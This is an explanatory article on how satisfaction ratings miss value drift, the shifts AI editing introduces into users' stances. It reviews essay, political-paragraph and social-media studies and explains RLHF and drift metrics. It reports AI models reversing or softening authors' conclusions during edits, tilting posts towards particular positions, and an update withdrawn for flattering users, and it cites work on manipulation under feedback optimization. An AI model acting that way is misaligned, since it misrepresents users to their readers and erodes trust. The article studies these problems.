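# When user satisfaction ratings miss changes in the values AI-assisted work expresses

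## What do satisfaction ratings record, and what is value drift in AI-assisted work?

People use AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft letters, tidy essays and think through decisions. Much of the evidence on how well the models help comes from users' satisfaction ratings. A *satisfaction rating* is any report by a user of how much they like a result or an interaction, such as a survey answer, a choice between two responses or a thumbs-up. AI companies use some of these ratings to train their models. *Value drift* is a systematic difference in stance, priorities or evaluative tone between AI-assisted work and what the same person would have produced unaided.

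In an invented example, a retired teacher writes to her town council about a plan to close the high street to cars. In her draft, she grants that the plan has good points but ends by telling the council to drop it. She asks a chatbot to fix the grammar and leave the rest alone. The chatbot makes the letter smoother and a little shorter, but it also changes her final request from dropping the plan to delaying it until the buses have improved. She reads the new version through, likes it, clicks thumbs-up and sends it. A councillor who sorts the letters will now count her as a conditional supporter.

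Something close to this happened to a real essay. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had commercial models revise essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021. One student had argued that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready. In a grammar edit, a Claude model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit reversed the comparison, turned a refusal into a postponement, and left a sentence that doesn't quite make sense. In the main comparisons, the models also received a human expert's comments on each draft, so some of the changes may be responses to those comments. Nobody showed the students the AI versions or asked how they liked them, so the contented teacher had to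 be invented.

### What counts as drift

Altered conclusions count as value drift when they shift in the same direction across many texts. A single one is just a bad edit. Abdulhai and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted the essays by meaning before and after revision. The students' own revisions made small changes in all directions, while revisions by three models from three companies made larger changes, mostly in one direction.

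Any such measurement needs an *unaided baseline*, meaning the text or decision that the person produced, or would have produced, without AI. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, collected this baseline directly. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs of political opinion themselves and then edited an AI version of each until it reflected their view. Outside a laboratory the baseline is usually hypothetical, since someone who hands the job to a chatbot at the start never writes an unaided version. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest using the text the person would have written if they had put in the time and effort. This is a more generous standard than the letter they would actually have written in ten minutes. If the AI adds an argument that the teacher would have found after another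 hour's thought, the addition counts as drift when compared with the hasty letter but not when compared with the careful one.

"Value drift" also has a different sense in the technical literature. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use it for shifts in the values a model expresses as its training proceeds. They put 550 questions on 11 topics to models at successive points in training and estimated how likely the answers were to support, oppose or stay neutral. In one small model, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 during a single stage of training. Drift in outputs, by contrast, is a difference between an AI-assisted text and its author's unaided text. It can occur even if the model's stances never change, because the model can still shift every letter it edits towards them.

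Value drift is harder to identify when a user's opinions may also change. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) imagines someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might pressure this person into ranking economic need above the forest, which would change their judgement. Or the person might still value the forest but run short of time and ask the assistant to draft a public comment, and the draft might misstate their position. The misstated comment is the clearest case of value drift, because the person's view has not changed. If the assistant has changed the person's mind, the comment may express the new view perfectly and still differ from anything they would have written alone. *Fidelity*, how closely an output expresses what its user holds or intends, is then high even though the distance from the baseline is large.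 A study that only compares texts cannot distinguish these cases.

Better prose is not value drift, though the two tend to occur together. Röttger and colleagues had a separate panel of readers rate the paragraphs on scales from 0 to 100 without knowing which ones came from an AI. The readers rated the AI versions 9.5 points clearer, and their writers 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident. Clarity is a matter of style and extremity a matter of stance, but confidence can be either. Cutting a stray "perhaps" is routine copy-editing, but it changes the writer's position if the writer meant it.

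### The kinds of rating

Four kinds of rating supply most of the evidence.

| Rating | Who gives it, and when | What it is about | What the rater cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey scale | Study participants or customers, after the task | The finished work, or the experience of producing it | Usually, the work they would have done alone |
| Pairwise choice | Paid annotators, or users who receive two answers at once | Which of two answers to the same request is better | Any answer outside the pair; for an annotator, what the person behind the request meant |
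| Thumbs click | Users who feel like clicking, during or after a chat | One answer | Other possible answers, later consequences, actions the model took out of view |
| A/B test | Two groups of users, often unaware of it, over days or weeks | Two versions of a model, through totals for each group | The other version, and the totals |

The wording of a satisfaction question can leave open what respondents are judging. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with "I was satisfied with the essay" and answered separately on whether it was in their own voice. Participants might have given the same satisfaction rating whether they were judging the essay's quality, how well it stated their opinion, or whether the task was an acceptable way to earn eight dollars in 35 minutes.

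Pairwise choices make up what developers call *preference data*. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce this to which answer won. An answer can win without being good, because it only has to be better than its rival. This seriously limits what the data can show about drift. If both edits of the teacher's letter soften her conclusion, choosing between them cannot reveal the softening. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues is unusual because the writers chose between the AI paragraph and their own, with their own version on the screen as the baseline.

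Chatbot companies mostly collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users provide them without being paid. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons why these ratings mislead. A user may rate advice before its bad effects appear, or be unable to see what the model did. In one of the paper's simulations, a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking fails, but the user knows only what the chatbot tells them. Feedback is also scarce. On Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand receives a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to an answer (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The hearts cluster in a few kinds of conversation, including personal writing, and users often leave one to say goodbye.

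An A/B test is mainly a way of counting the other kinds of judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users, then looks at aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had looked good on such a test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Usage is strictly a measure of *engagement* rather than a satisfaction rating. Engagement means the clicks, replies and time spent that platforms treat as a sign of what users want.

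### How ratings reach the model

The best-known way to use ratings to train a model is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI set out in 2022, in three steps.

1. Developers start with a model that has learned, from an enormous quantity of text, to continue whatever text it receives. They train it further on examples of requests with good responses, around 10,000 in the early recipes, until it answers questions instead of carrying on with them.
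2. People compare answers to the same request, over roughly 100,000 requests. From their choices a second model, the *reward model*, learns to give any answer a single number, which is higher the more likely people are to prefer that answer. When the judgement it predicts is a preference, another name for it is a preference model.
3. The original model writes answers to a further batch of requests and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning procedure then adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

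During the third step, nobody has to read the answers. The reward model scores them by predicting what raters would have said, so it cannot recover anything the raters' choices left out.

The link between choices and scores is usually a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

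If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so people should choose A in about 73 comparisons out of 100. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training starts with the choices people made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the choice made. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

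Suppose that annotators compare two edits of the teacher's letter. Edit A reads more smoothly but changes her conclusion, while edit B is clumsier and keeps it. If 73 in 100 annotators choose A, the reward model can fit their choices by scoring A one point higher than B. That point might come entirely from A's smoothness, or it might be a larger bonus for smoothness minus a small deduction for the changed conclusion. This comparison alone cannot distinguish the two possibilities, and reinforcement learning receives only one number per answer.

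Thumbs clicks do not come in pairs, so the formula does not apply to them directly. One solution is to predict the click. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million answers from Meta's chatbot, labelled 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not, to estimate the probability of a heart. They then used that probability as a reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside rewards for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). A 0 can come from a user who was unhappy that an edit had changed the argument and fixed it by hand, or from a happy user who did not leave a heart. Another solution is *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization*, which Williams and colleagues used in their simulations. It needs no separate reward model and trains the chatbot on single answers marked good or bad, making the good ones more likely and the bad ones less so.

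Human ratings are now one of several influences on how models behave. In the 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one component of a longer training process. For mathematics and similar tasks, a program can check whether the final answer is right and reward the model accordingly. For many other tasks, a model replaces the human judge and compares or grades answers, sometimes against a written list of principles or a rubric for the particular request. Each AI judgement costs less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human one. Companies also write down how they want their models to behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI says it combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answers, and that the relative weights of these signals shape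 the model's behaviour.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the human share still matters, because the leading companies do not publish the mix. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom list Anthropic as their affiliation, say that human feedback still plays a central role. The results of Bhatia and colleagues suggest it plays a smaller role in shaping stances, at least in the small open models they followed. Training on example answers set most of those models' stances, and later training on standard preference data changed them little. The preferred and rejected answers in that data mostly took nearly the same stance, so the choices between them carried little information about stance.

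### What makes a rating blind

A rating is *blind* to drift if it does not fall when drift rises and everything else that affects the rating, such as clarity, length, accuracy, politeness and time saved, stays the same. A researcher could test for blindness by having writers rate two edits of the same letter that match on all of these, one that keeps the writer's conclusion and one that alters it. The rating is blind if the altered version gets the same or higher marks on average.

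A rating can miss a change even when the person giving it noticed. The teacher's thumbs-up would look the same whether she overlooked the new ending, saw it and decided that changing it back wasn't worth the trouble, or liked it better.

A rating that is blind to drift can still correlate with it. Suppose satisfaction depends only on clarity and equals 3 plus half a point for each unit of clarity. A light edit that adds one unit of clarity and no drift scores 3.5. A heavy edit that adds three units of clarity and a lot of drift scores 4.5. Satisfaction rises with drift across these edits, although drift contributes nothing to it. This pattern can arise in practice, since the AI paragraphs that Röttger and colleagues collected were both clearer and more extreme. The correlation can also be negative. If the edits that distort a writer's meaning also tend to contain factual errors, satisfaction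 will fall as drift rises, and a blind rating will appear to detect drift. A raw correlation between ratings and drift, whatever its sign, therefore doesn't establish whether the rating is blind.

Ratings can also register large changes in values but miss smaller ones. The teacher would presumably give a lower rating to a letter that welcomed the street closure outright, but a letter that softened "no" to "not yet" is much easier to like.

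## How can drift be measured without asking the user?

The teacher's thumbs-up doesn't show that her letter changed, so someone has to compare the letter with what she would have written. Researchers have four main ways to do this. They can turn texts into coordinates and measure the distance between them, count words, score how far each text is for or against something, or show both versions to strangers who don't know which is which. The faster methods process thousands of texts in minutes, but they can miss a one-word change in meaning, such as "drop the plan" becoming "delay the plan".

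### Distance between meanings

A *sentence embedding* is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a trained model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the embeddings of two complaints about parking are closer to each other than to the embedding of a recipe. To measure an edit, researchers embed the text before and after the change and calculate how far the embedding moved and in which direction.

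Abdulhai and colleagues plotted the students' essays on self-driving cars this way, using the public dataset ArgRewrite-v2. The students wrote the essays as newspaper opinion pieces and revised them with the expert's comments before ChatGPT existed, so their revisions can serve as a baseline for writing without AI. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five instructions: revise the essay, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas. The models' versions fell in a region of the plot that contained none of the students' texts. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku least, and the instructions to finish or expand an essay produced the largest shifts.

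In one draft about self-driving cars, a student weighs both sides and ends by admitting "I am wary of the notion of automatic cars". When revising it, the student took a firmer line, adding that "we should not popularize self-driven cars into our society". GPT-5 mini, given a general instruction to revise the same draft, kept the wariness but concluded that "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology". Because the student and the model moved in opposite directions, comparing the model's version only with the draft would understate the drift. Another student argued against self-driving cars throughout, and GPT-5 mini's general revision kept that position. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the edits tended to favour the cars, but for these essays they rely on reading examples. The embeddings show that the shifts had a common direction but don't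 identify what it was.

The evidence of drift is weaker when someone only wants the grammar fixed. With the expert's comments in the prompt, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini shifted the essays by 0.033 and 0.042, as measured by one embedding. Without the comments, the shifts for all three models were between 0.010 and 0.013. Most of the shift therefore depended on the comments, which covered content as well as wording. The teacher sent her letter without expert comments, so her case resembles the condition with the smallest average shift. Even with a small average shift, an occasional edit can still reverse a conclusion.

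The "minimal edits" condition has a different problem. Its prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", a request for a new version of the whole text. In a second embedding, these rewrites by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.24 to 0.35, while their grammar edits moved them by 0.04 and 0.05. The large shifts in this condition are therefore evidence about rewriting and reveal little about what happens when a user asks for light edits.

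A large shift in a text's embedding does not necessarily mean that its values changed. The models removed anecdotes and made the prose more formal, and embeddings also reflect those changes. The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to the two along which the texts differ most, so any consistent difference between AI and student prose is likely to dominate them. Embeddings can also miss a real change of position. Two letters that differ by a single "not" may have similar embeddings because they share a topic and nearly all their words. The student who came out against self-driving cars kept most of the original draft, so the change may appear as only a short arrow on the plot.

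A researcher can find out what an embedding responds to by testing it on a task with a known answer. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a study of people editing AI drafts to match their own style, tested six embeddings designed to capture style before choosing one. The test was whether they could match unassisted texts to their authors. The best embedding ranked the right author first 45% of the time and the worst 23%, against about 1% by chance. An equivalent test for value drift would use some pairs of letters that differ only in their conclusion and others that differ only in polish. If polishing a letter moves it as far as reversing its conclusion does, distance in that embedding does not measure value drift.

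### Counting words

Word counts avoid relying on a model's idea of meaning. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares the proportions in which two texts use each word. Write P and Q for a word's share of each text and M for the average of the two shares. Then, summing over all words:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose the teacher's letter has 100 words and the chatbot changes only "drop" to "delay", neither of which occurs elsewhere. This changes her position, but the divergence is only 0.01. If the chatbot instead keeps "drop" and swaps thirty other words for synonyms that are new to the letter, the divergence is 0.30, even though her position is the same.

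In the essay data, the students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. This is good evidence that the models overwrote the students' vocabulary, and so perhaps their voice, but weak evidence about the students' opinions. *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (Wang and Spitz, 2025) measured changes in vocabulary and meaning separately when rephrasing tools reworked texts from several domains.

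Counting particular kinds of words measures values slightly more directly. Abdulhai and colleagues found that general revisions by the three models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% as they replaced personal experience with impersonal argument. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Using a dictionary that links English words to emotions, the researchers also found that the models' versions contained 37 to 54% more positive language and 24 to 38% more negative language. The emotional changes were larger without the expert's comments, so the comments did not inflate every measure. But since positive and negative words both became more common, these counts can't show which side an essay favoured. This kind of dictionary also ignores negation, so "safe" gets the same value in "not safe".

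### Scoring for and against

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured stance directly in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They took tweets and single-sentence arguments that earlier researchers had labelled by stance, on 13 contested topics including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) turned the arguments into posts and improved the tweets. The requests were ordinary, such as making a post more engaging or more polished, and the models had a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

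To score a text, the researchers first averaged the embeddings of the human texts in favour of a position, and did the same for those against it. This gave them two reference points for each topic. A new text's score depends on which point it is more similar to:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)/T))

Here s₁ is the similarity to the "in favour" average, s₂ is the similarity to the "against" average, and T sets how sharply the score responds to the difference. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula for preferences. A score near 0 means strongly against, and a score near 1 means strongly in favour. The final score was an average across five embedding models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. It picked the right side for about 87% of the human tweets and 90% of the arguments. Drift is the score after editing minus the score before.

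On each topic, the edits tended to lean one way. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, moved tweets towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" only on atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though a few combinations of model and topic had no clear lean. The main analysis leaves out edits that crossed from one side to the other, because a user would be unlikely to post them, but such edits were common on some topics. Gemma turned 61% of the tweets against feminism into posts that scored as supporting it, and only 0.4% went the other way. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. In one case, a Llama model rewrote a tweet tagged #AbortionIsMurder as a post tagged #ProChoice.

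Edits that favour both Clinton and Trump show no obvious political slant. Part of the pattern may be a general pull towards warmth and affirmation, which would fit the extra positive words in the student essays. That is still drift for an author who was attacking either candidate. But general warmth cannot explain all the changes. When Gemma drafted posts from arguments about the death penalty, 22% of the posts based on arguments in favour came out against it, while only 0.3% of those based on arguments against it came out in favour.

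These results assume that the classifiers score AI prose correctly, but their accuracy was measured on human texts. They were least accurate on feminism, at 82%, which was also the topic with the most lopsided flips. Random errors would not all fall on one side, but errors could if the classifiers tend to score polished, upbeat writing as support. In one tweet, someone was alarmed that people kept asking if they would become a vicar. After an edit added a request for prayers, the tweet's score on atheism fell from 0.231 to 0.061. The edited tweet has more religious language, but the author's view of atheism hasn't obviously changed.

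As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to hold views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The measured lean moved as expected, and the lean in favour of abortion reversed under conservative instructions, so the scores respond to real differences in stance. Their zero point could still be wrong, because scores that were all too high or too low by the same amount would move in the same way. Having people rate a sample of the edited posts would test for such an offset.

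Asking a model for its opinions is a poor substitute for measuring what it does to other people's writing. When the researchers compared the two across models and topics, the opinions that models expressed correlated only moderately (0.41) with the lean of their edits. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions when asked but still tended to shift posts against it when editing.

### From one post to a network

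Tsirtsis and colleagues also ask what happens when the same model edits posts throughout a social network. They extend the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. At every step they adopt a weighted average of that starting opinion and the opinions their contacts appear to hold. The weight on the starting opinion, λ, is called stubbornness. The AI alters each opinion on its way to the reader, and in the simplest version it pulls every opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards the AI's own neutral point. Call that fraction 1 − m. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, then:

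long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, the AI's neutral point is 0.80, and each edit closes a tenth of the gap, so the one-off shift is 0.04. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, and the average settles near 0.48. With a stubbornness of 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7 and the average reaches 0.59. The shift grows because people who read edited posts then write from their new position, and the AI edits those posts too.

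The researchers ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts, using the edits they had measured for Gemma. With 60% of users relying on the AI, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift, the highest ratio in any setting they tried. The users' opinions and stubbornness were made up, and the model assumes that readers take edited posts at face value. The simulations show how a small drift could build up, but nobody has yet measured this on a live platform.

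### Language models as judges

The classifiers failed on texts that take no side. This was a problem when Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a feature on the social network X that has its chatbot, Grok, explain posts to readers. Many of Grok's explanations were neutral, so the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.4, label each claim as for, against or neutral. A language model can follow a negation or concession that a word count would miss, but it has its own biases. If a model used as a judge treats cautious support for self-driving cars as neutral, it will label an essay "neutral" after an edit has moved it from opposition to cautious support. A judge whose training resembles that of the editing model could be especially prone to this error.

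The Grok study includes a comparison that avoids much of the problem of a biased judge. On 78 posts about abortion, half on each side, Grok's claims backed the pro-life posts more often than the pro-choice posts, by an estimated 24 percentage points. GPT-5.4 judged the claims, and bias in its judgments might explain some of that gap. But the researchers also removed each of X's four guidelines for Grok in turn, and found that including the one that invited challenges to "mainstream narratives" accounted for about 20 points of the gap. GPT-5.4 judged every version, so any constant bias would largely cancel out when the versions are compared.

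Abdulhai and colleagues used an AI judge on about 18,000 peer reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. For each of 9,000 papers, they compared one review that the commercial detector Pangram had classed as human with one it had classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews named clarity as a strength about a third less often, and reproducibility more than twice as often. They also gave higher scores. The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, but the averages in its results section are 4.43 and 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of 0.3. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, also found higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement. He argued that reviewers must be handing over their judgement, because rewording alone would leave the average unchanged. That would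 follow if AI use had been assigned at random, but reviewers chose whether to use it, and a reviewer short of time may be both more lenient and more likely to do so. Abdulhai and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, because pairing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. The detector is a smaller source of error. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, found that Pangram classed 3.1% of human reviews as AI-generated when an AI had only polished them.

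### Blind readers and the author's own number

The teacher wants to know what the councillor will conclude from her letter, and the most direct way to find out is to have people read it. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, writers rated their agreement with each political proposition from 0 to 100 and listed at least two reasons before writing their own paragraph. An AI model then used the rating, the reasons or that paragraph to produce another version, which the writers edited. The blind readers answered 29 questions about the writer's opinions, emotions, background and skill. Because the same writer produced both paragraphs, the kind of person who chooses to use AI cannot explain the difference between them, whereas it can in the peer reviews.

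Readers notice implications and tone that no word list covers, but they are expensive. The main study used 10,017 readers and collected 2.9 million ratings. Readers also make inferences that a text may not justify, such as taking fluent prose as a sign of confidence.

All of these methods can mislead if the unaided draft expresses its author badly, because distance from the draft might then be an improvement. Someone who struggles to write may leave out their main point, or sound angrier than they are. There is some evidence for this concern in the study, where writers who preferred the AI paragraph said in about half of the cases that it reflected their opinion better than their own had.

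We can use the rating from 0 to 100 to tell whether an edit moved the text toward the writer's view or away from it, because the writer gave the rating before writing anything. Collecting it does mean asking the user a question, but about the policy, not the text. Suppose the teacher rates her support for closing the high street at 10, but her own letter opens with so many concessions that readers guess 30. If readers of the AI version guess 15, the letter has drifted 15 points from her draft and come 15 points closer to her view. If they guess 45, it has drifted just as far but misrepresents her more than her draft did.

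This comparison could make an AI version that exaggerates the writer's position look more faithful than it is. Readers may guess closer to the middle of the scale than writers place themselves, perhaps because they are unsure, and exaggeration would then bring their guesses closer to the writer's number. Researchers could estimate this tendency by having readers guess the stance behind plain statements, such as "I am strongly against the plan", whose writers have also rated their own stance.

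A single number also leaves out priorities. The teacher might oppose the closure because her disabled neighbour needs to park near the chemist, while the edited letter opposes it because the shops would lose trade. Readers could guess 10 for both letters. Checking the final text against the reasons writers listed before drafting would reveal the substitution.

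## Do people stay satisfied when AI changes what their writing says?

In the experiments so far, people mostly stay satisfied. Those who let a model write much of an essay were about as satisfied as those who wrote alone, and most writers who compared an AI paragraph with their own preferred the AI's. The evidence is better for the paragraphs than for the essays. The direction of the change also seems inconsistent across experiments, because the AI-assisted essays were more neutral while the AI-assisted paragraphs were more opinionated.

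### An essay about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which they could use as much or as little as they liked.

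In a pilot with eight people, about half of those offered the model let it do much of the writing. The rest asked it for information or criticism, or ignored it. The researchers therefore divided the 55 people offered the model in the main study by how they used it. The 28 light users said the model had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs supported this. The other 27 were heavy users, and the main results compare them with the people who had no AI.

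Heavy users were much less likely to feel that the essay was in their own voice. Judging from the test statistic, the gap was about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average), which is very large for a survey question. Heavy users also felt less creative, by about half a standard deviation. But the question was "How creative do you feel you were in writing the essay?", so someone who had the AI do most of the work could give a low answer even if the essay was original.

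The heavy users and the people without AI gave similar satisfaction ratings. Saved effort does not easily explain this, because the heavy users reported about as much struggle with the writing and as much difficulty organising their thoughts. On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues call the combination a "paradox of preferences".

The study is too small to establish that the groups were equally satisfied. With 27 people in one group and 45 in the other, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, but only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5. Even if both groups had given the same average rating, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about half a standard deviation either way. Satisfaction could therefore have fallen by nearly as much as creativity did, though a fall as large as the one in voice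 is much less plausible.

Heavy users may also have differed from the other participants to begin with. Participants were randomly offered the model, but they decided for themselves how much to use it. Someone who finds essays tedious may be more likely both to delegate the writing and to be content with any passable result. The light users' ratings were close to those of the people without AI, which would be expected if heavy use caused the loss of voice, but also if people who care about their voice avoid heavy use. Comparing all 55 people offered the model with all 45 others would solve this problem but dilute the effect. If light users wrote just as they would have without AI, the differences would shrink by about half, and the smaller ones might no longer be detectable.

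A conference version of the work, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, reports the same loss of voice and creativity among 50 users. It may not be independent evidence, since some of these users could also be among the 100.

### Did the essays misstate their authors?

Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o label whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase. If the reported significance test compared the two proportions, its result implies that roughly 42% of the unaided essays and 71% of the heavy users' essays were neutral.

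The heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns as the unaided essays, and they relied more on statistics and expert opinion where the unaided ones drew on personal experience.

The researchers conclude that the neutral essays failed to convey what their users thought. The experiment can't establish this, because nobody asked the participants for their opinion about money and happiness before they wrote. Some published chat logs also fit other explanations. One participant asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs but can't find true happiness through money alone. The model wrote it, and the paper presents the finished essay as an example of a neutral one. If that thesis was the participant's own view, the essay expressed it well.

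Another participant asked the model for an objective opening, then a more subjective passage, then a conclusion that drew on both. The resulting essay was neutral, but the participant had never given the model an opinion to preserve. They might have taken a side if they had worked alone, in which case the essay did drift from what they would have written. They might equally have had no strong view.

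The heavy users noticed that their writing had changed. A company would have missed this if it had asked them only about satisfaction, but would have found it by asking about voice. It could not have learned from either question whether the essay's conclusion was the user's own. The survey had no rating scale for that, only an open-ended question about how well the essay reflected the writer's views and style.

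### Editing a draft until it sounds right

People might recover their voice by editing the model's text. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* describes an experiment at the University of Maryland in which 81 people tried this on writing where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and condolence letters. Each person wrote two pieces alone. For each of four more pieces, they supplied some details, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini and spent at least two minutes editing it. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well each text captured their style. The researchers compared these ratings with results from the style embedding that had been best at matching texts to their authors.

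By this measure, editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation closer to the participants' unaided writing, but the drafts remained much closer to AI text than to anything the participants had written alone. A participant's edited draft was also more similar to other participants' edited drafts than to that participant's own unaided work. The participants had changed "cozy" to "comfortable", removed flowery phrases and corrected details, but they left many of the same AI patterns.

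They didn't feel this difference. On average, they rated their edited drafts as about as representative of their style as the pieces they had written alone (a gap of 0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.19). This is much better evidence of equality than the satisfaction result in the essay experiment, because the interval rules out all but small differences.

Perceived and measured style were weakly correlated within a person's texts (0.244), so each accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Judged by the embedding, a participant who felt that one draft sounded more like them than another was somewhat more likely to be right than wrong.

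Similarity to a person's unaided writing may not be a fair standard. The researchers had only two unaided texts per person, from different tasks, so an apology might be compared with a wedding speech. They also found that edits containing apparent typos or unusual punctuation made texts measurably more like the person's own writing. Plenty of people would be happy to lose their typos and wouldn't consider them part of who they are.

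The rating procedure may also have mattered. Participants who edited an AI draft rated it alongside their edited version, which may have made their version look better by comparison. Heavy AI users in the essay experiment rated only their final essay. This difference could help explain why the heavy users felt a large loss of voice and the editors felt none, although the editors had also spent time making the text their own. When asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 of the 81 editors chose editing an AI draft, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the AI draft unchanged.

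These changes concern style, which can change without any change in values, but some of the edits were about values too. Several participants added explicitly religious language to eulogies and condolence letters, and one said the wording came from the Church of England. These participants had noticed that something important to them was missing. People may not notice as easily when AI softens their argument.

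### Writers who preferred the AI's version

Röttger and colleagues studied opinions directly. In their main study, each of the 1,501 writers produced both an unaided paragraph and an AI-assisted one, which avoids the problem of people choosing how much AI to use. The writers gave their views on three British policy proposals, such as compulsory Covid-19 vaccination, from a pool of 100. The AI versions came from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o.

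Writers were asked to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. When they did, the edited text was typically 96% the same, measured by characters changed. They then chose which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI version saved them no work.

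This is better evidence about satisfaction than the essay survey. The sample is much larger, the writers saw both versions, and the question was about communicating their opinion rather than liking the text. It still doesn't show that they would make the same choice for a letter to their employer or council. The paragraphs had no consequences for the writers, and people may check more carefully when their writing does.

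The AI version gave the blind readers a different impression of the same person. On 100-point scales, they rated the paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and the writers 9.6 points more optimistic, 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 3.7 points less angry. The writers also seemed better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. These figures exclude cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, so they describe text that people had seen and were willing to use.

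The change was about half as large when the writer gave the model a full draft as when they gave it less. Readers rated 20 qualities on a 100-point scale, and the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating from the writer and 10.2 when it had a list of reasons. The shift was 6.0 points when the model was asked to improve a finished paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite one. The three models differed little, with average shifts between 8.6 and 8.8 points.

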